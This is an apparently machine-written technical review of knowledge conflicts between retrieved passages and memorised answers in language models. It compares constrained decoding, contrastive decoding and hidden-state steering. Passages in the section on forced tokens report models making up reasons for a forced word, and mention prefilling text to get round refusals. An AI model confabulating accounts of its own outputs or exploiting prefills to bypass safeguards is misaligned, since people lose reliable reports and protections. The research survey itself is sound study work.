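# Suppressing or overriding a language model's prior: constrained decoding and hidden-state intervention compared

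## Why does a model repeat what it learned when the passage says otherwise?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Training on a very large body of text stores many facts in the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. People who build applications on these models often add a document to the prompt so that the answer can draw on material newer or more specialised than the training text. When a search step chooses the document, this is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model sometimes repeats the learned answer anyway. Researchers have measured how often this happens and have built methods to make the model more likely to follow the document. Some of these methods act on the output, while others change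 the computation inside the network as it runs.

Capital cities are the usual test case, as in the prompt "The capital of France is Lyon. Q: What is the capital of France? A:". Without the first sentence, almost any model answers Paris. Paris is the model's *prior*, or parametric answer, which it gives from its trained weights when the prompt contains no passage. Lyon is the *contextual answer*, which the passage states or implies. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the two differ.

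Here the prior is right and the passage is wrong. Much of the research uses false passages like this because they are easy to make and score. In practice, people are mostly interested in the opposite case, where the passage is right and the prior is wrong. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match still has Argentina as its prior, and a sentence in the prompt about the final should override it.

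### From prompt to answer

The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically about 30 in a model with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each token position the network maintains one vector, the *hidden state*, and every layer adds something to it. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, write the step at layer $l$ as

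$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + u_l$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state after the layer, $a_l$ the output of the layer's attention module and $u_l$ the output of its feed-forward module. Since layers only add, the hidden state is a running sum, and researchers call that sum the *residual stream*.

Attention moves information between positions. Just after "A:" in the example prompt, each attention module assigns weights to the earlier positions and adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. Information about "Lyon" can reach the answer position only through attention. The feed-forward module works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, reduces some of the results to zero or near zero, and multiplies the results by another matrix. Researchers often describe this module as a store of keys and values. A pattern such as "France" together with "capital" activates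 certain units, and the output matrix adds what training associated with those units, in this case a push toward "Paris".

After the last layer the network normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

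Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose Paris has a logit of 12, Lyon 11, and every other token far less. Paris then has a probability of about 73% and Lyon about 27%. A decoding rule picks the next token, either by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The process then repeats with the new token added to the text.

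Because the hidden state is a sum, the gap between the two answers splits into contributions from the separate modules. Treating the normalisation as roughly linear, as Ma and colleagues do, gives

$$z_{\text{Lyon}} - z_{\text{Paris}} \approx (w_{\text{Lyon}} - w_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot \Big( h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + u_l) \Big)$$

where each $w$ is a row of the unembedding matrix and $L$ is the number of layers. Every module moves the gap up or down by some amount, and under greedy decoding the model repeats its prior when the total comes out negative. Anything that changes the answer, whether a reworded question or a deliberate edit in layer 20, either shifts this total or alters the logits afterwards.

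### Suppressing and overriding

There are four kinds of intervention, depending on whether they act before or after the logits are computed and whether they suppress or override the prior. *Suppressing* weakens the signal for the prior and lets the model choose among what remains. *Overriding* adds enough support for a chosen answer that the model outputs it, whatever it would otherwise have produced.

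| | At the output | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppress the prior** | Lower the score of Paris, then let the decoding rule choose | Shrink or remove the contributions that write Paris into the hidden states |
| **Override the prior** | Force the decoding rule to emit Lyon | Add a vector toward Lyon that is large enough to outweigh everything else |

Two kinds of method work at the output. *Constrained decoding* chooses tokens under a rule that forbids some or forces one. *Contrastive decoding* reweights the token probabilities by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passage. *Hidden-state intervention* changes the hidden states, or the components that write to them, while the model runs, but not the weights.

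If Paris is suppressed, the model may produce Lyon, but it may also produce Marseille. Overriding avoids that risk but requires choosing Lyon beforehand. Hidden-state intervention also needs access to the network's internals, which is one reason most experiments with these methods use open-weight models, whose weights (also called parameters) anyone can download. The models used usually have 7 to 13 billion parameters. Researchers have tested the unmodified behaviour of commercial models more widely.

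### Test sets and a strict score

NQ-Swap is one of three collections of questions that recur in this work. It goes back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the answers in passages from the Natural Questions dataset with other names, dates or numbers. The resulting passages can be odd, such as one in which the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter.

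Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced the ConFiQA dataset in *Context-DPO*. They drew facts about popular entities from the database Wikidata, had GPT-4 write passages around them, and swapped in false answers along with all their aliases. The dataset has three parts of 6,000 items each: single-fact questions, questions that chain two to four facts with one false, and chained questions in which every fact is false.

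*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) introduces ParaConflict, a dataset covering six kinds of fact: world capitals, athletes' sports, book authors, official languages, company headquarters and company founders. Each question appears with no conflict, with a single contradicting sentence, and with a coherent paragraph that argues for the false answer.

Many of the experiments report *exact match*, the share of responses that are identical to the expected answer after minor tidying. A reply in a full sentence therefore fails even if it contains the right answer. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Bi and colleagues found the passage's answer in 61.5% of Llama-2-7B-chat's responses, but exact match was only 0.5%. A prompt that presented the passage as somebody's opinion and told the model to follow it raised these figures to 77.3% and 54.7% respectively.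 Most of the rise in exact match must reflect shorter replies, since the share of responses containing the passage's answer rose by only 16 points. Exact match will therefore overstate the benefit of any intervention that also shortens replies.

### How often the prior wins

Models repeat the learned answer almost never in some published studies and most of the time in others. Longpre and colleagues found that their models kept the original answer at least 83% of the time when it was a number, the replacement was text, and the question resembled the training data. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found far less repetition in a model that read many retrieved passages at once. Its memorisation ratio, the share of prior answers among all prior and contextual answers, stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA,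 another question set.

Experiments that use false passages may exaggerate how often models repeat what they learned. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, kept only questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory, then gave it a genuine document containing the right answer. Across three open-weight models and six datasets, the models repeated their wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Errors were still common. Llama-2-7B repeated its original answer in 1.6% of cases on average and gave a different incorrect answer in 21.3%, so this model misread the document far more often than it fell back on memory. Models repeated their original answer more often when the document also happened to mention it.

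Bi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in the same year. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer in 12.1% of responses and the original answer in 56.7%. They concluded that more advanced models follow passages less. Their passages contradicted well-known facts about famous people and places, so it is reasonable for a capable model to discount them.

A September 2026 replication by Fouilhé and colleagues helps to explain the spread. It reran a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick on 31 open-weight models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same kind of prompt as the Lyon example. The researchers paired 218 countries with other countries' capitals to make 47,299 prompts, and added the five other fact types in ParaConflict. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). Averaged over all models, the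 memorised answer appeared in 30% of the capital-city prompts, 58% of those about official languages and 7% of those about company founders. The low rates are partly due to models not knowing the facts. The smaller models could not name a single book author even without a contradicting sentence, so they had no prior to repeat.

Of the 31 models, 17 repeated the memorised answer clearly more often when the country was one that appears frequently in ordinary text. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. They were trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the older Pythia models, and may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well. The frequency measure may also be a poor match for their undisclosed training data. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, lowered the rate of memorised answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9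 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3.

The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. With the plain question-and-answer format, the assistant version of Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital. When Fouilhé and colleagues ended the prompt with "Of course, the capital of … is", it gave the memorised capital 95% of the time, with the contradicting sentence unchanged. When the prompt stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model gave that capital between 85% and 97% of the time. Replacing the bare sentence with a coherent paragraph raised the rate of answers that followed the passage in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. Placing an irrelevant paragraph about plant biology between the false statement and the question raised this rate from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by as much as 39 points in other models. A rate measured with one prompt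 format therefore depends as much on that format as on the model.

Jeripity Venkata (May 2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier studies disagree because they put models in different situations. The study used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and sorted them by their subjects' Wikipedia page views. Each contradicting passage was one confident sentence. In one set-up, the model received only this sentence and the question. In another, the conversation contained the model's own answer before the contradicting sentence appeared. In a further test, on 100 of the questions, the model was told which source to use. The table gives the percentage of responses that adopted the passage's answer.

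| Model | Passage alone, well-known facts | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

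All five models gave the passage's answer at or near 100% of the time when told to use only the document. At least for the three commercial models, this one-line instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study.

Two features of the design limit what these results show. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly with no passage, so many of the displaced priors were wrong, and probably weakly stored. The turn after the model's own answer also opened with "New source disagrees", and that warning may have caused some of the drop. DeepSeek's low figures need to be qualified further, because it gave neither answer in about a quarter of those responses.

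Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, selected facts more strictly, keeping one only if the model gave the same answer under several phrasings and rejected the alternative. They compared passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. When told to rely on the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. When told to rely on its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. So the prior affected answers on the first task and the passage affected them on the second, even though the prompt named the source to use. Contradictions hardly affected performance when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage.

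The 31-point loss contrasts with the near-perfect compliance that Jeripity Venkata found under a similar instruction. The two studies used different models and formats, with Sun and colleagues asking for an explanation followed by a choice among four options. Their test was also harder because they selected for firmly held facts and used absurd passages.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements, from November, in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions that every model had answered correctly in at least 80% of repeated trials, so the false passages conflicted with what the models already knew. The models mostly adopted the passage's false answer, except on FaithEval, a set whose passages contradict common sense outright. GPT and Claude kept their priors most often. Only about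 a third of the responses mentioned any conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the prior. The most common failure was adopting the false answer without mentioning the conflict. The samples were small, with at most 50 candidate questions from each source, but the results don't support the 2024 idea that better models simply ignore passages.

Tests that use short factual questions may also overstate how much a conflict disturbs ordinary writing. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had models turn true, false and fictional data about Czech and Slovak subjects into prose. The model Kimi K3 rated texts from false data just 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts from true data, but the gap was three to four times larger when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was the judge. Knowledge conflicts can also distort the grading. Sun and colleagues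 found that GPT-4o marked some answers wrong because they were false in the real world, although they matched the passage.

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that two ordinary 8-billion-parameter models assign to the competing answers in NQ-Swap. With no intervention, Qwen3-8B favoured the contextual answer in 88% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 83%. By that measure, a method that tries to weaken the prior can gain at most 12 points on Qwen and 17 on Llama.

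### Where in the network the prior takes over

The *logit lens* applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. This produces a ranking of the whole vocabulary for that layer. If Lyon ranks first at layer 18 and Paris ranks first at layer 32, something between those layers reversed their order.

Fouilhé and colleagues applied the lens to all 31 models, with 500 capital-city prompts in each condition, and tracked the difference in log-probability between the contextual and the memorised answer. In every model family, the two separated decisively only in the second half of the network. The difference may arise before the lens can detect it, since earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that the final matrix cannot decode. In some models, the lens output makes little sense until the late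 layers.

Ma and colleagues tracked the rank of the passage's answer across layers in 500 conflict cases from Natural Questions. In 282 cases, the passage's answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final output. In 154 of these, it ranked first in the middle layers and fell later, and in the other 128 it led until the last layer. The researchers attribute these losses to certain deep feed-forward modules, which they argue overwrite what attention has brought in from the passage. Their method for correcting this is based on such findings, as are several others that weaken feed-forward modules or attention heads.

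If the explanation is right, the two patterns need different treatment. A modest correction to the logits may be enough when the passage's answer falls behind only at the last step. But if that answer drops out halfway, many later layers build on a state that already favours the prior.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some changes of rank may be legitimate steps in the model's processing. The criterion is also easy to meet, since a word need only rank first at one of about 30 layers. A prominent word from the passage could do so for a layer or two just because attention has copied it, whether or not it answers the question. Counting how often other prominent words from the passage rise and fall in the same way would show how many of the 282 cases are lost answers.

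The lens also misses information in the hidden state that lies along certain directions, because the unembedding matrix barely responds to them and they have almost no effect on the logits. Kuleshova and colleagues took the 5% of directions with the weakest effect and shuffled their contents among the token positions in layers 20 to 23. Qwen3-8B's preference for the contextual answer on NQ-Swap fell from 88% to 22%, whereas shuffling a comparable set of ordinary directions reduced it only to 81%. The model still scored at least 93% on yes-or-no questions with no passage, so it had kept its stored facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the preference fell less, from 83% to 65%.

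After the shuffle, the prior answer and an unrelated wrong answer became more likely by almost the same amount. These models can therefore give the prior answer because the mechanism for using the passage has failed, even if no module promotes Paris in particular. Suppressing Paris would not repair that mechanism.

The same part of a network can promote the learned answer with one type of passage and the passage's answer with another. Li and colleagues disabled individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, in the small model Gemma-2b. Disabling one head raised the probability of the contextual answer by 0.13 when the conflict was a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the conflict was a coherent paragraph. Two of the four heads that mattered most with single sentences reversed their effect in this way. An intervention that targets heads identified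 with one type of passage can therefore target the wrong heads for another.

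## What does forcing an output token change, and what does it leave alone?

In constrained decoding, the network computes its logits as usual, and the software applies a rule to them before it picks a token. This does not require knowing which attention heads or feed-forward modules favour the prior.

### Masks, bans and forced tokens

Developers mostly use constrained decoding to keep output in a fixed format, such as program code or JSON, a notation for structured data. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the general procedure. At each step a checker finds the tokens after which no valid completion would be possible. The decoder masks these tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero, and then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability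 of a token $t$ in $A$ is

$$p_A(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{v \in A} p(v)}$$

and every other token gets zero.

The same procedure works against a prior. The decoder can ban Paris by allowing every other token, keep the answer within the passage by allowing only words that occur there, or force Lyon by allowing only Lyon. It can also force a whole prefix, such as "According to the passage, the capital is", by allowing only one chosen token at each step.

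All of these are limiting cases of a softer operation that adds a bonus $b$ to the logit of every token in $A$. Increasing $b$ by 1 multiplies the odds of an allowed token against a disallowed one by $e$, or about 2.7. As $b$ grows without limit, the probabilities approach those under the mask. Contrastive decoding uses finite adjustments computed separately for each token.

Suppose Paris has a logit of 12, Lyon 11 and Marseille 9, and all other tokens have much lower logits. The passage mentions Lyon but neither of the other cities.

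| Rule | Paris | Lyon | Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| Bonus of 3 for Lyon | 12% | 88% | 1% |
| Ban Paris | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Only words from the passage | 0% | about 100% | 0% |
| Force Lyon | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The bonus and the ban both raise Lyon's probability to 88%, but the most likely error after the bonus is still Paris, while after the ban it is Marseille. A ban also preserves the odds between the remaining answers, so Lyon is still about seven times as likely as Marseille. It therefore suppresses the prior without adding support for the passage. Restricting the answer to the passage's words in effect overrides the prior here, because the passage contains only one plausible city.

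### After the forced token

Forcing Lyon changes nothing that the network has already computed. Attention in these models runs only backwards, from later positions to earlier ones, so the prompt's hidden states stay the same, including the one at "A:" that gave Paris a probability of 71%. At the next step, the software feeds Lyon in as the newest token. Its vector enters the first layer at a new position, which all later positions can attend to. They can also still attend to the earlier positions, including any information there that favours Paris. The model may carry on as though Lyon were its own answer, or it may add that the capital is really Paris.

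Even a phrase with no factual content can shift later hidden states. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 image captions. They compared the similarities among its final-layer hidden states with the similarities among an image model's representations of the matching pictures. When they inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of the response, agreement between the two sets of similarities rose sharply before the response described anything about the scene.

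The same researchers also fed Qwen3 text written by another model, OLMo3-7B-Think. As they averaged in more of this text, the agreement first rose and then fell. They suspect it fell because some statements contradicted what Qwen3 had learned, such as one that placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station near Toronto. They did not rerun the comparison with the false statements corrected, so another difference between the two models' texts could be responsible. If they are right, forcing a false answer may degrade the hidden states for the rest of the response.

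A model can also depart from text that someone has put into its response. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. From 1,527 questions, the researchers kept those that a given model answered the same way under seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option as the first 25 or so words of the answer, as the reasoning before it, or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

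When text was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted answer in 49% of cases. In about half of those, it did not later identify the text as foreign. When the inserted text opened the answer, the model more often identified the insertion but followed it anyway (28% of cases) than departed from it without identifying it (12%). It never flagged its own text as inserted. The prompts contained no passage supporting the inserted answer, so resistance to a forced token could well be weaker when a document in the prompt supports it.

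### Forced words and earlier activations

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the hidden states before a forced word affect how a model later explains it. Lindsey ran the experiment at Anthropic on the company's Claude models, showing the model a sentence, asking for the word that came to mind, and forcing a random word, such as "bread", as the reply. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

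In the next condition, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at positions before the forced word. The vector was the model's hidden state just before a reply about bread, minus the average hidden state for 100 other words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the forced word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Adding the vector after the forced word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still transcribe the original sentence, to check that the vector had not overwritten the input.

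The model's account of the forced word therefore depended partly on hidden states that forcing does not change. In the capital-city example, forcing Lyon could likewise leave evidence of Paris at earlier positions, and that evidence would be available to later positions. But Lindsey's forced words were random, while Lyon is already a strong candidate when the passage names it, so the mismatch would be smaller.

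The result is also limited because it comes from 50 pairs of sentences and words and very few prompt templates. The vectors may carry meanings besides the intended word, and nothing like this injection occurs in training. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. Anthropic also trains its models to resist prefilled text, which people use to get around refusals, so models from other developers may behave differently. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads compare the word produced with the one predicted earlier, but the experiment did not identify them.

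### Spellings and synonyms

Banning an answer is harder than banning a token because a model can write the same word with different tokens. A vocabulary may contain "Paris" with and without a leading space, and the model can also spell the name out of smaller pieces or write it in capitals. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) had to account for the versions with and without a space when calculating how much probability a list of permitted names removed. A reliable ban has to check the text as the model generates it. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) also found that rules that don't align with the model's usual tokens can lower accuracy considerably.

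A ban on every spelling of "Paris" still lets the model write "the City of Light". In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can express a judgement when its usual label is blocked. They asked four small Qwen models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Impressive" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell from 82–95% to 76–86%. The models still mostly expressed the right judgement, even though the prompt told them to use the two blocked words. The test was preliminary, and it supplied the alternatives, which an ordinary ban would not do.

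### Masking one token at a time

Allowed answers longer than one token create a further problem. Suppose the tokenizer splits Paris into "Par" and "is", and the passage mentions Lyon and Parthenay, a small town in western France. The decoder allows only places named in the passage. The model gives "Par" a probability of 73% and Lyon 27%. After "Par", it gives "is" 99.9% and "thenay" 0.1%.

At the first step, the mask allows both "Par" and "Lyon" because each can begin a permitted name. At the second step, it blocks "is", leaving only "thenay". Sampling therefore produces Parthenay 73% of the time, although the unconstrained model would have written it in fewer than one case in a thousand. Greedy decoding produces it every time. The prior favors "Par", and the mask then forces a completion that neither the model nor the passage supported.

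The alternative is to condition on the whole answer, by taking the model's probabilities for complete answers, discarding the forbidden ones and rescaling the rest. Lyon then has 0.27 and Parthenay 0.73 × 0.001, so Lyon comes out at 99.7%. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show how to get this result one token at a time. Each token's probability has to be weighted by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to complete a valid answer:

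$$q(t \mid \text{text so far}) \propto p(t \mid \text{text so far}) \cdot c(\text{text so far}, t)$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.001 for "Par" and 1 for "Lyon". Ordinary masking treats $c$ as 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however improbable that ending is.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the distortion with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, about 90% of its outputs ended in 1. They then added a grammar that accepted 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. Only 30% of the masked outputs ended in 1, because each time the model began with 0, the mask forced four more zeros. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the arithmetic for a model that assigns all strings equal probability. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so each should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 probability 1/2.

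The simplest remedy is to draw complete answers until one is valid. This gives exactly the correct distribution, and in the Parthenay example it would take fewer than four attempts on average, but it becomes impractical when valid answers are rare. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, learns from each sample which beginnings tend to lead to invalid answers, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it can need thousands of samples to start converging. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model to estimate $c$ from information the checker already has. On average, the full versions of their method had a KL divergence from the correct distribution four to five times smaller than masking did, and they took at most 1.25 times as long.

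These corrections change only the output probabilities, not the hidden states, and they don't favour the passage. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines the aim as preserving the ratio between the probabilities that the unconstrained model gives any two valid answers. If the rule permits both Paris and Lyon, Paris stays more probable under a perfect correction.

### When constraints help or harm

In their October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mask cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided that the answer is allowed and that the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. If $Y^*$ is the correct answer and $Z_t$ is the share of probability that the mask keeps at step $t$ on the way to it, then

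$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

No $Z_t$ exceeds 1, so the masked probability is at least as high as the original. It is higher whenever the mask removes a token that the model could have chosen at some step in this sequence.

A decoder can satisfy the theorem's guarantee and still usually give a wrong answer. In the Parthenay example, the mask removes almost nothing at the first step, so Lyon's probability stays at 27% and the decoder is wrong 73% of the time. Conditioning on the whole answer would have made it right almost always.

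Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases for constraints that also cover the reasoning that leads to an answer. Accuracy falls to zero if the constraint excludes every correct path, and is perfect if it keeps only correct paths. A constraint that keeps some correct and some incorrect paths can help or harm. In a knowledge conflict, restricting answers to the passage's words therefore guarantees failure whenever the right answer is not among them. A constraint can also exclude needed output by accident. Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Li, Zhang and Lv in which a JSON rule stopped open-weight models from calling any external tools because it forbade the bracket that begins a tool call.

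Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on arithmetic and on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names. On the puzzle, enforcing the output format left Llama3-8B's accuracy at 53.6%, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed a, a, d and y in its reasoning but answered "aaday". With the four-letter rule, it answered "aady". Such a rule helps because it gives the model correct information about the answer. Forcing responses to open with "Let's think step by step" had less consistent effects. It generally improved accuracy on mathematics problems but lowered it by 6.6 points for Qwen3.5-4B on a set of competition questions.

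Some of the largest gains from constrained decoding came purely from making answers readable by the scoring software. When the prompt asked for arithmetic answers in JSON, Gemma2-9B scored 0% without constraints and 86.7% with them. The software could read only 0.2% of the unconstrained responses, so the 0% score hardly measures the model's arithmetic.

Lee's August 2026 study measured how much of a constraint's benefit comes from this kind of repair. The models had to choose one of ten software tools for a user's request, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Lee compared three conditions with identical prompts: free generation, generation that stopped after one line, and one-line answers restricted to the ten names and "None". The second condition separates the effect of stopping early from the effect of the list. The main experiment used three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters,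 in English and Korean.

For requests that no tool could meet, the smallest model's accuracy in Korean fell by 20 points when generation stopped after one line. Also constraining the output to the list raised it by 19.5 points. Comparing only free and constrained output would have shown a net drop of half a point, and the constraint would have seemed to do nothing. Across all the models and both languages, the list turned 698 wrong answers on such requests into correct refusals. Most of this gain came from repairing unreadable output, since 545 of the original answers contained no readable choice. The other 153 were readable but wrong, so the list also changed some decisions.

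The full constraint made the models more likely to name a tool than free generation did. Accuracy rose in all six combinations of model and language when a tool was needed. When no tool was suitable, accuracy fell clearly in four of the six, by as much as 29.5 points, even though "None" was always available.

Repair matters in knowledge-conflict experiments because many of them score answers by exact match. A rule that only enforced short answers could therefore raise scores greatly without changing which answer the model ranks highest.

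Lee also found that the amount of probability the list removed at the first token strongly predicted harm when it was above about 48%, but did not predict harm below that. The analysis was exploratory and the models were small. If the pattern holds more widely, banning a strong prior is risky, since a prior with a probability of 71% is well above that threshold.

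## How does contrastive decoding subtract the prior?

Banning "Paris" works only if someone already knows that the model's prior favours it. Contrastive decoding can be used without knowing this in advance, because it runs the model a second time without the passage and treats the tokens favoured in that run as the prior. It then lowers those tokens' scores accordingly.

### One score from two runs

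The standard version for knowledge conflicts is context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*. At each step the software obtains two sets of probabilities for the next token: $p_{\text{ctx}}$ from the prompt with the passage, and $p_{\text{prior}}$ from the question alone. It combines them as

$$p_{\text{CAD}}(t) \propto p_{\text{ctx}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(t)}{p_{\text{prior}}(t)}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(t)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{prior}}(t)^{\alpha}}$$

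The ratio in brackets measures how much the passage raised or lowered a token's probability, and its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between the passage and the token. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the intervention strength, and at $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to ordinary decoding.

Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Lyon 0.1 without the passage, and 0.6 and 0.4 with it. Greedy decoding still answers Paris. With $\alpha = 1$, Paris scores 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 and Lyon scores 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6. Rescaled to add up to one, these scores become 0.2 and 0.8, so the answer is now Lyon.

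In terms of logits, the same calculation is

$$z_{\text{CAD}} = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{ctx}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{prior}}$$

which is where the subtraction comes in. It amounts to giving each token its own bonus or penalty, here −0.41 for Paris and +1.39 for Lyon. Nobody has to choose Lyon beforehand. If the passage had raised Marseille more, Marseille would have received the larger bonus.

CAD suppresses the prior only in these scores. The run with the passage computes its hidden states exactly as in ordinary decoding, and the hidden state at the answer position still gives Paris a 60% probability after CAD has picked Lyon. The software then adds Lyon to both prompts, so both runs continue from the same generated text (Tao and Agrawal, 2026, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*). From then on, CAD affects the network only as a forced token does.

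Some variants use the network's hidden states without changing them. *FIDES* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states of the two runs to set how strongly to contrast each token, but it adjusts only the logits. The strength varies by token because conflict tends to concentrate on the few tokens that carry the answer, while words such as "the" need little adjustment.

All these methods need access to the logits, which rules out commercial models that return only text. Running the model twice also roughly doubles the computation.

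### Results from 2023 to 2026

Shi and colleagues found large gains when they tested CAD on models from 2021 to early 2023, mostly without instruction tuning. On NQ-Swap, CAD raised exact match from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B and from 16.1% to 36.8% for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. On MemoTrap, which asks for a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early", LLaMA-30B improved from 25.8% to 50.6%. The largest FLAN-T5 model, which was instruction-tuned, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap.

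Weakening wrong priors cannot explain all of CAD's gains, because CAD also raised LLaMA-30B's exact-match score from 23.8% to 34.0% with the unaltered Natural Questions passages. Either the model was underusing passages in general, or CAD made its correct answers more likely to pass the exact-match test.

Newer models have less room for improvement. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, November 2026) tested CAD on six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. CAD scored 7.8 points higher than ordinary sampling on the false passages of NQ-Swap and FaithEval, but 2.1 points lower on three sets of unaltered passages. The benefit varied widely between models. On NQ-Swap, CAD raised F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, by 12.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by less than half a point for Qwen3-1.7B.

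### The tipping point

In the worked example, the odds of Paris over Lyon are 9 to 1 without the passage and 1.5 to 1 with it, so the passage divides the odds by 6. CAD divides them by a further $6^{\alpha}$. The two cities become equally likely when $6^{\alpha} = 1.5$, or at $\alpha \approx 0.23$.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, a paper from June, generalise this calculation. They place contrastive methods in a *power family* with a single parameter $\tau$:

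$$q_\tau(t) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(t)^{1-\tau}\; p_{\text{ctx}}(t)^{\tau}$$

The formula gives the probabilities without the passage at $\tau = 0$ and with it at $\tau = 1$. Values in between interpolate between the two. Values above 1 extrapolate, because the exponent on $p_{\text{prior}}$ becomes negative and the formula divides by the prior. CAD corresponds to $\tau = 1 + \alpha$.

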